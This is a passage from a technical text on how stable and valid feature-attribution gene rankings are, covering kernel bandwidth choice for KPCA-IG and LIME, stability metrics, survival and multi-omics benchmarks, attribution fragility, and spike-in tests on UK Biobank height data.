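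Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proved that the weights behave in the way needed for this argument. As the bandwidth grows, the components of Gaussian kernel PCA converge to those of ordinary PCA, apart from a change of scale. The bandwidth needed depends on ρ, the largest distance between two samples divided by the median distance. Across 30 datasets, ρ ranged from 1.15 to 1,806, and the first component typically began to converge when the bandwidth h was about ρ times the median distance. The first five components together usually began to converge at a bandwidth several times wider, which ρ predicted less well. One badly measured sample far from all the others can therefore change the bandwidth needed for the map to resemble PCA.

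When the bandwidth is very narrow, the similarity between any two different samples is close to 0, so the kernel matrix is nearly the identity matrix. After centering, the nonzero eigenvalues are almost equal. No direction then explains much more variance than another, so the principal components are arbitrary.

In practice, tiny differences in similarity break the tie. The two closest samples have the largest similarity, so the first component separates them from the rest, and the scores reflect how those two samples differ from each other. If a laboratory measured one tumor twice, the closest pair would probably be those two measurements, and the top-ranked genes would be the ones whose values happened to differ between them.

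### Four patients and two genes

Suppose four patients have the values (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5) for genes A and B. Gene A divides them into two groups that are 6 units apart, while gene B varies by 1 unit within each group. At every σ, the first component separates the groups, with weights of ½ for the two patients in one group and −½ for the two in the other.

All four patients have derivatives of the same size, so the scores on this component are simple formulas:

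- Gene A: 6σ (e^(−36σ) + e^(−37σ))
- Gene B: σ (e^(−σ) − e^(−37σ))

The exponents come from the squared distances, which are 1 within a group and 36 or 37 between groups.

| σ | Similarity across the groups (same B) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.083 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.37 |

At σ = 0.01, A scores 28 times as high as B. This is close to the PCA result, in which the first component is A alone. The order flips at about σ = 0.07. At σ = 1, A's score is practically zero, although A is still the only gene that distinguishes the groups.

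This is a form of saturation. At σ = 1, the coordinate has a peak at A = 3 and a trough at A = −3, and it is almost flat in between. Every patient is at the peak or the trough, where the slope is zero, yet lowering A from 3 to 2 would reduce a patient's coordinate from 0.68 to 0.25. Gene B has the opposite problem because the coordinate's slope along B is steep at each patient, even though patients in the same group with B = 0.5 and B = −0.5 have identical coordinates.

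Integrating the gradient from one group to the other correctly identifies A as the main contributor. Along the straight line from (−3, −0.5) to (3, 0.5) at σ = 1, the component changes by 1.37. Integrated Gradients splits this into about 1.46 for A and −0.09 for B. The method works on a map coordinate without modification, but the user has to supply the two endpoints.

### Why the bandwidth must grow with the number of genes

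The squared distance between two patients is a sum with one term per gene. If the genes are standardized, each term averages 2 for two randomly chosen patients, so the mean squared distance over p genes is 2p. With σ = 0.1, the typical similarity is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, for two genes. For 2,000 genes it is e^(−400), or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, so the kernel matrix is effectively the identity.

Setting σ to 1/(2p) keeps the typical similarity at e⁻¹ regardless of p. This corresponds to a bandwidth of √p, or about 45 units for 2,000 genes. Values ten times smaller or larger produce very different kernel matrices:

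| σ | Typical similarity | σ for 2,000 genes | σ for 54,613 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(20p) | 0.90 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1/(2p) | 0.37 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5/p | 0.00005 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the liver data, with 54,613 scaled probes, Briscik and colleagues set σ to 10⁻⁵ using a heuristic that aimed for high explained variance and a clear map. This value is close to 1/(2p), where p is the number of probes. They also had to adjust σ whenever they rebuilt the map from fewer probes, because a map of five probes needs a σ of about 0.1, roughly 10,000 times larger.

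The mean squared distance is 2p whether or not the genes are correlated, but correlation affects how much the distances vary. If the 2,000 genes were independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distances would be about 3% of their mean, so all pairs of patients would be about equally far apart.

In that situation, kernel PCA adds little to ordinary PCA. Suppose all the squared distances lie within 10% of 2p. At σ = 1/(2p), the similarities range only from 0.33 to 0.41, and the exponential is almost a straight line over that range. Centering a matrix that is linear in the squared distances gives ordinary PCA, so the ranking is close to the PCA ranking even though the typical similarity is far from 1. With σ ten times larger, the closest pairs are about seven times as similar as the most distant ones, and nearest neighbors start to dominate. The squared distances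 between real tumors vary more than this because genes are correlated and tumors fall into subtypes. Still, a user who has chosen a kernel to find curved structure should check whether the list differs from the PCA list at all.

### Ways to choose a bandwidth

A common default is to set h to the median distance between samples. For standardized genes, this gives σ ≈ 1/(4p) and a typical similarity of 0.61. It also places the typical pair at the distance where the kernel's derivative is largest. The median adapts to data the user has not standardized, and a few outliers distort it less than they distort the mean. However, it doesn't account for whether the samples form groups.

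*Kernel Principal Component Analysis and its Applications in Face Recognition* (2012) suggests that the bandwidth should ideally be larger than the distances within groups and smaller than the distances between them. In the four-patient example, h would be between 1 and 6, and A ranks first when h is above about 2.6. Since the groups are usually unknown, the paper instead sets h to five times the mean distance from a sample to its nearest neighbor. This rule may not work well with thousands of nearly independent genes, where the nearest neighbor is almost as far away as a typical sample. The typical similarity would then be about 0.98, and kernel PCA would give almost the same result as ordinary PCA.

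Choosing the σ that maximizes explained variance has a similar bias. In the four-patient example, the first component explains 97% of the variance at σ = 0.01 and 52% at σ = 1. The share is highest as σ approaches zero, so this criterion would select ordinary PCA. The percentages are also hard to compare because changing σ changes both the total variance and the part the component explains.

In *Adaptive Kernel Selection for Kernelized Diffusion Maps* (April 2026), Aboussaad, Miraoui and colleagues found a related bias in a method that, like kernel PCA, computes coordinates from a kernel. They simulated data with two informative features and four that only added fast fluctuations. When they chose the bandwidth by the sum of the leading eigenvalues on held-out data, the kernel was about 100 times as wide as when they chose it by the gap between the last retained eigenvalue and the next one.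 The gap criterion recovered the correct coordinates better, scoring 0.79 against 0.51, where 1 is perfect. An equal mixture of ten bandwidths, which requires no selection, scored slightly higher still, at 0.82. *Classification of local ultraluminous infrared galaxies and quasars* (2022) also uses a spectral gap to set the kernel parameter and the number of components for kernel PCA.

If an outcome is available, it can guide the choice of bandwidth. Fukumizu and Leng try each candidate kernel, project the samples onto the resulting directions, and keep the kernel that gives the lowest cross-validated error for a nearest-neighbor predictor. They note that linear features, such as those their method produces, depend less on the kernel than nonlinear features do. In a survival study, choosing the kernel this way favors maps that are relevant to survival. But several bandwidths may predict equally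 well and still rank the genes differently. If the outcome was used to choose σ, any test of the ranking against that outcome needs patients whose data were not used in the choice.

### One bandwidth per gene, and bandwidths learned by gradient

A single σ treats every gene alike, so hundreds of irrelevant genes can dominate the distances. Amato, Guignard and colleagues (2020), in *On Feature Selection Using Anisotropic General Regression Neural Network*, give each feature its own bandwidth hᵢ:

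k(x, x′) = exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (2hᵢ²)).

Amato and colleagues' model predicts a sample's outcome as an average of the other samples' outcomes, weighted by this kernel, and training adjusts the bandwidths to reduce the error. A feature with a very large bandwidth has almost no effect on the similarities, so the features can be ranked by their learned bandwidths, smallest first. After rescaling every feature from 0 to 1, they keep the features with a bandwidth of at most 1.

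Amato and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two relevant features, three redundant ones computed from them, and three irrelevant ones. Over 100 simulated datasets at each of three sample sizes, the two relevant features had the smallest bandwidths on average. When they shuffled one relevant feature, its bandwidth rose above the threshold and those of two redundant features tended to fall, presumably because the model used them as substitutes. However, the smallest sample size was 2,000 and none of the datasets had more than 31 features, which is a much easier problem than fitting 2,000 bandwidths to data from a few hundred patients.

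D'Agostino, Ilievski and Shoemaker (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces and Discovering Important Features*, learn a full matrix that can also stretch the kernel along combinations of features, and they rank features using the matrix's eigenvectors. For 2,000 genes, the matrix would have about two million free entries. Without a penalty on large entries, which correspond to narrow bandwidths, the fitted function could become very sharply peaked. In their experiments, this penalty appeared to matter more than the usual penalty on the model's weights.

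Aboussaad and colleagues found the same tendency without an outcome to fit. They adjusted the bandwidth by gradient descent on an objective that rewards large eigenvalues and penalizes coordinates that are not orthonormal (uncorrelated and of equal variance). The bandwidth tended to shrink toward zero, even when they started it at the value chosen by cross-validation. They attribute this to the penalty outweighing the eigenvalue term, since narrow kernels produce sharply localized coordinates that easily satisfy the orthonormality condition. When they removed the penalty, the bandwidth could grow without limit. That version scored 0.95 on one problem but only about 0.5 on two others.

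A collapse toward zero would be particularly damaging for a gene ranking, because the optimizer's objective could improve steadily while the ranking increasingly reflected differences between nearest neighbors. Aboussaad and colleagues got better results by dropping the orthonormality penalty and keeping each bandwidth within a factor of e (about 2.7) of the cross-validated value. This raised the score from 0.977 to 0.991 on one problem but lowered it from 0.980 to 0.963 on another. On the first problem, the learned bandwidths were very close to the upper limit, so the limit partly determined the result.

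### Kernel width in LIME

LIME, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, has the same problem. It makes thousands of altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and a kernel width ν determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

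*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) derives the limits of the coefficients as the number of copies grows. By default, LIME for tables divides each feature into four bins and gives a copy with m features outside the original's bins the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)). The paper gives the default width ν as √(0.75d) for d features. Since LIME picks bins at random, an average copy has 0.75d features in a different bin, so its weight is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. The default therefore amounts to the median-distance rule, and it grows with the square root of the number of features for the same reason.

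The two limits also resemble those of KPCA-IG. As ν shrinks to zero, every coefficient tends to zero. As ν grows, each coefficient approaches 4/3 times the difference between the model's average output over copies that share the original's bin for that feature and its average output over all copies. Between the limits, a coefficient can change sign. In the paper's example, a model trained on wine data, one feature appears to lower the prediction at some values of ν and raise it at others. If the model is linear, the coefficients do not depend on ν. A coefficient that changes with ν therefore indicates nonlinearity, provided there are enough copies to rule out sampling noise.

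*s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) found the same sensitivity in a random forest trained on wine data, where a width of 0.1 made all the coefficients zero. Papers give conflicting advice about which width to use. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends wide kernels, to avoid the range where coefficients vanish or flip. In a simulation from *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024), narrower kernels recovered the planted structure more clearly, and the paper notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data. *OptiLIME* (2020) helps explain the conflict. As the width grows, the linear model fits the original model less well, but explanations become more stable from run to run, so choosing the width by stability alone would always favor the widest kernel.

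### Sweeping the bandwidth

No criterion identifies a single correct bandwidth, so a researcher should compute the ranking at many bandwidths. For KPCA-IG on standardized genes, a reasonable sweep covers two orders of magnitude in σ, from 1/(20p) to 5/p, with about nine values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. For p = 2,000 genes, this range runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻³. The researcher should keep the number of retained components and the preprocessing fixed, and compare only the ranks across the sweep, because the size of the scores changes with σ.

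The next step is to count how many of the top 100 genes at each σ are also in the top 100 at 1/(2p), and to plot that overlap against log σ. Two random lists of 100 genes out of 2,000 would share about five. If the overlap stays high around 1/(2p), the exact choice hardly matters there, but if it drops steeply, the published list would depend on an arbitrary setting. Adding ordinary PCA to the plot shows whether the kernel has changed the ranking. Genes that are missing from the PCA list but stay in the top 100 over several neighboring bandwidths are the best candidates for curved effects.

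The researcher should then report only the genes that stay in the top 100 across the whole sweep. This may eliminate nearly every gene, because the components can be close to arbitrary at the narrowest bandwidths. The researcher can shorten the range for a reason that comes from the kernel matrix, such as almost all the similarities being below 0.01, but not because a favorite gene dropped out. The report should state the range in either case.

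In the four-patient example, the mean squared distance is about 25, so the natural value of σ is 0.04. If σ were swept from 0.004 to 0.4, gene A would rank first up to about 0.07 and gene B would rank first above that. A reversal like this is a good reason to integrate the gradient between the groups before discarding either gene.

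## Checking whether the ranking is stable

The bandwidth sweep is one kind of stability check, but a ranking from a trained network also depends on many other choices, some of them random.

### What to vary

A stability check should vary one thing at a time, because a change in the ranking means something different in each case:

| What to vary | What to keep fixed | What it means if the ranking changes |
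|---|---|---|
| The method's own sampling | Network and patients | The method used too few random draws |
| Random seed | Training data and architecture | Networks trained on the same data use the genes differently |
| Data split | Architecture and the patients to explain | The ranking depends on which patients the study happened to recruit |
| Architecture | Data | The ranking partly reflects the design of the network |
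| Small changes to the input | Network | Attributions change over distances smaller than the measurement error |
| Baseline | Network and patients | The top genes depend on the comparison the user chose |

Only the first failure has a simple fix, which is to use more computation. The ranking can change between seeds even when the attribution method works correctly, because each seed produces a different network and each ranking describes only its own network.

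*The Attribution Impossibility* shows how varying two things at once makes results hard to interpret. When each of 50 tree-based models had its own seed and its own train–test split, 162 pairs of features (37%) had an unstable order. When only the seed varied, 102 pairs (23%) did. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test sets, but the training data also changed in the first experiment, so the difference could come from either.

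### Measuring agreement

*Spearman correlation* compares two complete rankings of n features. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. What counts as a high value depends on the number of features ranked. Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026), in *Limitations of MMSE in Cognitive Assessment*, used Integrated Gradients to rank four features in a model of cognitive impairment: a cognitive test score, brain volume, age and sex. Across five data splits, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Choi and colleagues call this moderate stability but describe the explanations as robust. With four features, two random rankings have a correlation of 0.6 or more about 21% of the time, so 0.64 is weak evidence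 of stability.

With 2,000 genes, most of the Spearman correlation between two rankings comes from genes nobody will follow up. Suppose the top 100 genes trade places with the next 100 and the other 1,800 keep their ranks. The two top-100 lists have no genes in common, but the correlation is still 0.9985.

The *Kuncheva index* looks only at the top k features and corrects for chance. If two lists share r features,

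K = (r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n).

For the top 100 of 2,000 genes, two random lists share 100²/2,000 = 5 genes on average, so K = (r − 5)/95, where r is the number of genes the two lists share. An index of 0.41 means that the lists share 5 + 0.41 × 95 ≈ 44 genes. The lowest possible value here is −0.05, for lists that share no genes.

The same index value can come from very different results. An average overlap of 44 could mean that about 42 genes appear in every list and the rest of each list is random, or that 227 genes each have a 44% chance of appearing, in which case no gene is dependable. A researcher therefore also needs each gene's selection frequency, the share of runs in which it reaches the top 100.

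The *relative standard deviation* describes one gene's score across runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean,

RSDᵢ = sᵢ / āᵢ.

Suppose two genes have mean scores of 0.50 and 0.49, each with a relative standard deviation of 5%. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, they will change places in about 39% of runs. Averaging scores over several models reduces the variation. On simulated data with 20 features, *The Attribution Impossibility* found that the relative standard deviation approached 1% with about 25 models. At 1%, the two genes would change places about 8% of the time.

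*k-stability* asks how far down the list the order is reliable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, introduced it in August 2026 for methods that use random sampling. They run a method 50 times on the same input, which gives each feature a distribution of scores. The distance between the distributions p and q of two features is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q),

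which is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the top k features are all at least a threshold distance apart. Conti and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9.

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means a distance Δ apart, they show that

d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 then requires means about 2.7 standard deviations apart. To be 100-stable, a gene list would need a first score at least 264 standard deviations above its hundredth. That is hopeless for 2,000 genes with many near-ties, and a biologist rarely needs the exact order anyway.

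A variant for groups of features suits gene lists better because it only requires each selected feature to be well separated from each unselected one. A longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one. On data about customers leaving a company, the top six features in LIME's explanations met this condition for about 60% of inputs, while the top four met it for only about 30%.

Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and a fixed number of steps gives the same scores every time, so repeated runs on one network cannot show whether the ranking is stable. The formulas would also work on scores from retrained networks, although Conti and colleagues did not test this.

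### The 2026 survival benchmark

The running example comes from one of the largest stability tests on gene expression. In April 2026, Zuo and colleagues analyzed 6,248 tumor samples from 15 cancer types. For each type, they trained 50 networks by running five-fold cross-validation ten times. They ranked the 2,000 genes with six methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, and permutation importance. Permutation importance shuffles one gene's values among patients and records how much the C-index falls.

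They scored the top 100 genes in three ways. Stability was the Kuncheva index between networks for the same cancer. Prognostic genes were those with a significant association with survival when tested alone (p < 0.05). Database support counted how often the 100 genes appeared in four databases of cancer genes and drug targets, so the maximum was 400. The medians across cancers show how differently three of the methods performed:

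| Method | Stability | Prognostic genes | Database hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Highest of six | 37.5 | Second of six |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Third of six | About 26 | 139.5 |
| Permutation importance | About 0.02 | About 29 | 122 |

The five methods that use the network's internals were far more stable than permutation importance, whose lists shared only about seven genes, barely more than expected by chance. DeepSHAP did best overall. In lower-grade glioma, a type of brain tumor, its median index was just over 0.41, and a median of 96 of its top 100 genes were prognostic.

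Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure of permutation importance to shuffling, which breaks the correlations between genes and creates unrealistic patient data. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that shuffling one gene out of 2,000 changes the C-index so little that the ranking mostly reflects noise.

Even 44 shared genes may be optimistic, because within one round of five-fold cross-validation, any two networks share three-quarters of the patients available for training. Gene lists from separate hospitals would probably agree less, as happened when Ein-Dor and colleagues imitated independent groups of patients.

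### Whether stability indicates biological validity

Zuo and colleagues propose stability as a practical proxy for biological validity, arguing that real biological signals, unlike noise, should recur across data splits. They found that more stable rankings contained more prognostic genes, even after adjusting for network accuracy. In lower-grade glioma and endometrial cancer, more accurate networks also had more stable rankings, with correlations above 0.7. This relationship was weak or absent in cancers that the networks predicted poorly, including colorectal and stomach cancer.

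The comparison between methods fits the claim less well. Permutation importance produced nearly random lists, yet they contained slightly more prognostic genes than the much more stable lists from layer-wise relevance propagation, and they had 87% as many database hits. Judging roughly from these lists, perhaps 29 of any 100 genes would pass the survival test by chance in a typical cancer. The study did not include random lists, which would have measured this directly.

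Signal strength could also explain much of the correlation. In a cancer where many genes are strongly associated with survival, networks tend to agree on the top genes, and those genes tend to pass a survival test. Adjusting for the C-index removes only part of this effect. "Validity" here means association with survival, which Venet and colleagues found even in random gene sets. A difference between laboratories or a general cell proliferation signal could recur in every split and produce a stable list.

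Stability is still useful for screening. A gene that appears in only one run out of 50 is a poor candidate for laboratory testing, even though it may turn out to matter. Among the genes that appear in all 50, stability doesn't show which ones cause the disease and which merely accompany it.

### The 2025 multi-omics study

*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* looked more closely at how the rankings of individual molecules vary between runs. The data came from human lung cells infected with influenza. In the main experiments, small networks used protein and metabolite levels in 60 samples to tell infected cells from uninfected ones, and DeepSHAP ranked the molecules. The study trained ten networks for each setting. Every training step used all the training samples, so the variation between runs came from the initial weights and from dropout, which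 randomly switches off units during training.

Some molecules ranked near the top in one run and below the median in another. Even those with the best average ranks sometimes fell to the middle of the list. Others usually ranked low but occasionally reached the top, so a researcher who had trained only one network could easily have picked one of them as a biomarker.

On the same infection task with lipids added, every network classified a held-out test set perfectly, so accuracy did not reveal that their rankings differed. Random forests trained on only the top 10% of molecules from each network's ranking also predicted well. When many molecules carry the same information, models can predict well from different subsets of them.

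The stability of the rankings also depended on the network's architecture. The study added up to 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and compared the new rankings with the originals, using a version of Kendall's rank correlation that gives more weight to the top ranks. In one design, resizing the layers as noise increased kept the rankings more stable but made the predictions worse. When the protein layers started out larger, the networks that kept their original layer sizes had the more stable rankings instead. Choosing an architecture for stability alone could therefore lead to worse predictions.

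The order of attribution methods by stability can also differ between studies. *Causal Integrated Gradients* found Integrated Gradients more stable than DeepSHAP across seeds in all 13 gene groups, whereas DeepSHAP was the most stable method in the survival benchmark. These results need not conflict, because the first study compared whole rankings across seeds and the second compared the top 100 across data splits.

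### How a tiny change in the input can alter the attributions

An attribution can change while the prediction stays the same. In the earlier ripple example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), saliency ranks x₂ first at (0, 0). Raising x₂ by 0.0016 brings its gradient to almost zero and raises the output by 0.01. Lowering x₁ by 0.01 cancels that increase. These small changes to the input leave the output the same, but x₁ now ranks first.

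A small change δ to the input alters the output by about ∇f · δ and the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If δ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient but lies in a direction of strong curvature, the attributions change while the prediction stays almost the same.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to photographs that would alter the attributions. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusted pixel values in the direction that most altered the attributions, kept each pixel's total change imperceptible, and discarded images whose predicted label changed. In one case, a network still labeled the image a trailer truck, but the highest attributions had moved to a cloud above it.

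Random changes of the same size also had a large effect. For all three attribution methods tested, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, which suggests that many pixels swapped ranks with similar neighbors. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) also found that adding mild noise to handwritten digits considerably changed the explanations but barely changed the predicted probability.

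When a model has many inputs, a worst-case shift in them can have a much larger effect than a random shift of the same size. In a weighted sum of 2,000 gene values, with equal-sized weights whose squares add up to 1, shifting every value by 0.01 up or down at random typically moves the sum by about 0.01. Matching each shift to the sign of its weight moves the sum by 0.45. Random measurement noise is the more relevant test for gene rankings because deliberate attacks on them are unlikely. But a systematic difference between two laboratories isn't random and could happen to shift the values in a direction to which the ranking is sensitive.

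Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the attribution method is not necessarily wrong. Saliency gives the correct gradient at both inputs, and the gradient differs between them. They also found Integrated Gradients the hardest of the three methods to disturb. In the example above, it can't assign x₂ more than 0.02 with any baseline, because x₂ can't change the output by more than that.

Shapley values have a similar protection. Lin, Covert and Lee, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, assume the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. If the method replaces missing features with baseline values or random draws from the data, each Shapley value can then change by at most 2L per unit of distance. No such bound holds for the gradient, which can jump even when L is small. The same reasoning applies to retraining. If the outputs of two networks never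 differ by more than 0.01 on any input, real or artificial, their Shapley values differ by at most 0.02, although their gradients can still be completely different.

### Defenses and their limits

One defense is to make the network smoother by replacing ReLUs with smooth units, penalizing curvature, or training on deliberately perturbed inputs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) report that several such methods take about four times as much computation as ordinary training. They propose using a larger learning rate instead, which tends to lead to flatter solutions with almost no extra computation. The gains often do not carry over to explanations based on the attention weights of standard transformers.

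Another defense is a mathematical guarantee. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) add noise to an image 100 times and check whether each pixel is in the top K% of attributions each time. They certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it falls on the same side of the cutoff more than 75% of the time. For a certified pixel, no sufficiently small change to the image can change which side it falls on most often. At the input layer, saliency and Integrated Gradients had almost no certifiable pixels, while layer-wise relevance propagation did much better.

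The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the original attributions. It also covers only small changes. The standard setting allows a total change of 0.10, which is less than 0.0003 per value when spread evenly over a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, criticize earlier certificates for relying on heavily smoothed classifiers and being overly conservative, and offer a probabilistic guarantee that needs less smoothing.

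None of these defenses establishes faithfulness. *φ-Table* notes that smoothing and robust training can make explanations less sensitive without keeping them faithful. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds that a stable explanation does not guarantee that the model uses the right features. Training a smoother network also replaces the model, so the new model's ranking does not validate the original model's ranking.

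### Perfect stability without information

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary scores get a perfect stability result as long as they are distinct and never change. For example, a program could rank the genes alphabetically without using the network, giving the first a score of 2,000, the second 1,999, and so on. Every run would return the same scores, so the Spearman correlation and the Kuncheva index would both be 1, the relative standard deviation would be 0, and k-stability would reach its maximum of 2,000. The ranking would be the same for a network that predicts survival well, one that guesses, and one trained on a different disease.

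Anani and colleagues computed gradients at the last spatial layer of an image network and got almost the same grid pattern for every image. The pattern had high certification rates but located objects no better than chance.

Summary scores can hide instability. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reliability index as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and explanations after small changes. An explanation that is the same for every input scores 1. If Δ is an ordinary distance, the index also depends on the units of the attributions, so dividing every attribution by 100 can raise it from 0.5 to 0.99.

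*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) rescales attributions to sum to 1 before comparing them. It first adds a tiny constant to every score because some explanations are all zeros. This turns an all-zero explanation into an even split among the features, and an explanation that stays all-zero under noise gets a perfect robustness score. The framework measures fidelity separately but combines it with robustness in a weighted average, so high robustness can partly make up for low fidelity.

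A gene ranking may be stable partly because of the data, not the network. Every Integrated Gradients score includes the gene's distance from the baseline as a factor, and that distance is the same for every seed. If the data isn't standardized, genes that vary a lot between patients will tend to score high in every run. Comparing the ranking with one based only on each gene's average distance from the baseline shows how much of it this distance accounts for.

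### A protocol for testing and reporting

The numbers below are reasonable defaults for a survival network with 2,000 genes, and the researcher should settle on them before looking at any ranking. Setting aside a fifth of the patients ensures that predictions are explained for the same patients throughout.

1. **Sampling.** If the method uses random draws, increase their number until two runs on the same network share at least 95 of the top 100 genes. Doing this first keeps sampling noise out of the later comparisons.
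2. **Seeds.** Train 25 networks on the same patients, changing only the seed.
3. **Splits.** Divide the training patients at random into two halves with no patients in common, train a network on each half with the same seed, and compare the two lists. Repeat this 25 times. Because each network sees only half the data, the result will probably understate the stability of a ranking from all of it.
4. **Architecture.** Train ten networks with each of two other designs that predict about equally well. Compare the overlap between designs with the overlap between seeds, since changing the design also changes the initial weights.
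5. **Input noise.** Make 20 noisy copies of each explained patient, with noise that matches the variation between repeat measurements of one sample.
6. **Baseline.** Repeat the ranking with a second defensible baseline.

If a gene's true selection frequency is 80%, the estimate from 25 networks has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Using ten networks would raise the error to 13 points.

For the final ranking, the researcher can average each patient's signed attributions over the 25 seeds, then take absolute values and pool them over patients. With Integrated Gradients and a shared baseline, the averaged attributions are exactly those of a model that averages the 25 networks' outputs. The ranking therefore describes that combined model, and the paper should report that model's accuracy. Averaging over seeds does not reduce the uncertainty from having only a few hundred patients.

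A simple reporting rule is to name only genes that are in the top 100 of the final ranking and also reach the top 100 in at least 80% of the networks, counted separately for seeds and for splits. The 80% threshold is a convention, but a gene placed at random would reach the top 100 only 5% of the time. If only 12 genes pass, the paper should list only those 12. It should give each gene's two frequencies and a separate Kuncheva index for every test, because an average could hide a complete failure in one test. It should also mark any gene that drops out under input noise, another architecture or the second baseline.

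## Checking the ranking against planted features, decoys and a randomized model

Two rankings can be almost equally stable and still differ greatly in how many important features they place near the top. When Reynolds and Pan added SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients in their benchmark on human height, a score's typical variation between training runs fell only from 46% to 43% of its mean, but the share of one type of important variant ranked in the top 1% rose from 39% to 99%. They could measure this improvement only because they had planted those variants themselves.

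### The UK Biobank height study

The December 2025 study uses the UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health information on about 500,000 people. After exclusions, roughly 300,000 people and more than half a million genetic variants remained. Reynolds and Pan trained twelve networks to predict height, adjusted for age and sex, from how many copies of each variant a person carries. One network also received 400 planted variants, or spike-ins, and another received a decoy for every real variant. The other ten differed from one another only in their random seed.

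The spike-ins came in four types, with 100 of each:

- **Additive:** each copy changes height by the same amount.
- **Dominant:** one copy has the same effect as two.
- **Recessive:** only two copies have an effect.
- **Epistatic:** the variants act in pairs, and neither has much effect alone.

Reynolds and Pan created the spike-ins by drawing genotypes whose correlations with people's actual heights ranged from 0.018 to 0.070. The strongest spike-in therefore explains only about 0.5% of the variation in height.

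Recall is the share of spike-ins that a method ranks near the top, which in the results below means the top 1%, or 5,530 variants. A random ranking would place about one spike-in of each type there. The last row shows results from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests each variant separately with a linear model.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
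| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Saliency, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GWAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT gave almost the same results as Integrated Gradients, with and without smoothing.

Every method found all the additive spike-ins. Without smoothing, Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on the recessive spike-ins, but its recall rose to 0.35 in the top 5%, compared with 0.47 for saliency and 0.16 for the GWAS. The networks' clearest advantage was on epistatic pairs, which testing one variant at a time can hardly detect. In the top 20%, the GWAS found 7% of these pairs, fewer than a random ranking would, while the network methods found 43% to 51%.

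Across the ten networks, the median relative standard deviation of a variant's score was 0.38 for saliency, 0.46 for Integrated Gradients and 0.43 for Integrated Gradients with smoothing. At 0.46, a variant with twice another's average score would rank below it in about one run in six, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. Scores varied less in networks with two hidden layers instead of three, with medians of about 0.3.

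Reynolds and Pan combined recall, precision and stability into one score by taking their geometric mean. The plain gradient scored highest at 0.66, followed by smoothed Integrated Gradients at 0.64 and the unsmoothed version at 0.53. However, smoothed Integrated Gradients found more spike-ins than the plain gradient, 244 against 234, and the plain gradient's 0.02 lead in the combined score might disappear with retraining because recall and precision each come from a single trained network. The overall recall also depends on the equal mix of effect types. For a trait with almost entirely additive effects, the methods would have nearly the same recall.

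The spike-ins were probably easier to find than real variants. Except for the epistatic pairs, they had no close neighbors carrying the same information. Reynolds and Pan derived the genotypes from height itself, so the spike-ins also reflect differences in height that come from nutrition and other non-genetic causes. If the correlations were spread evenly over the stated range, the 200 additive and dominant spike-ins could together predict about 30% of the variation in height.

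### Turning precision into a count of decoys

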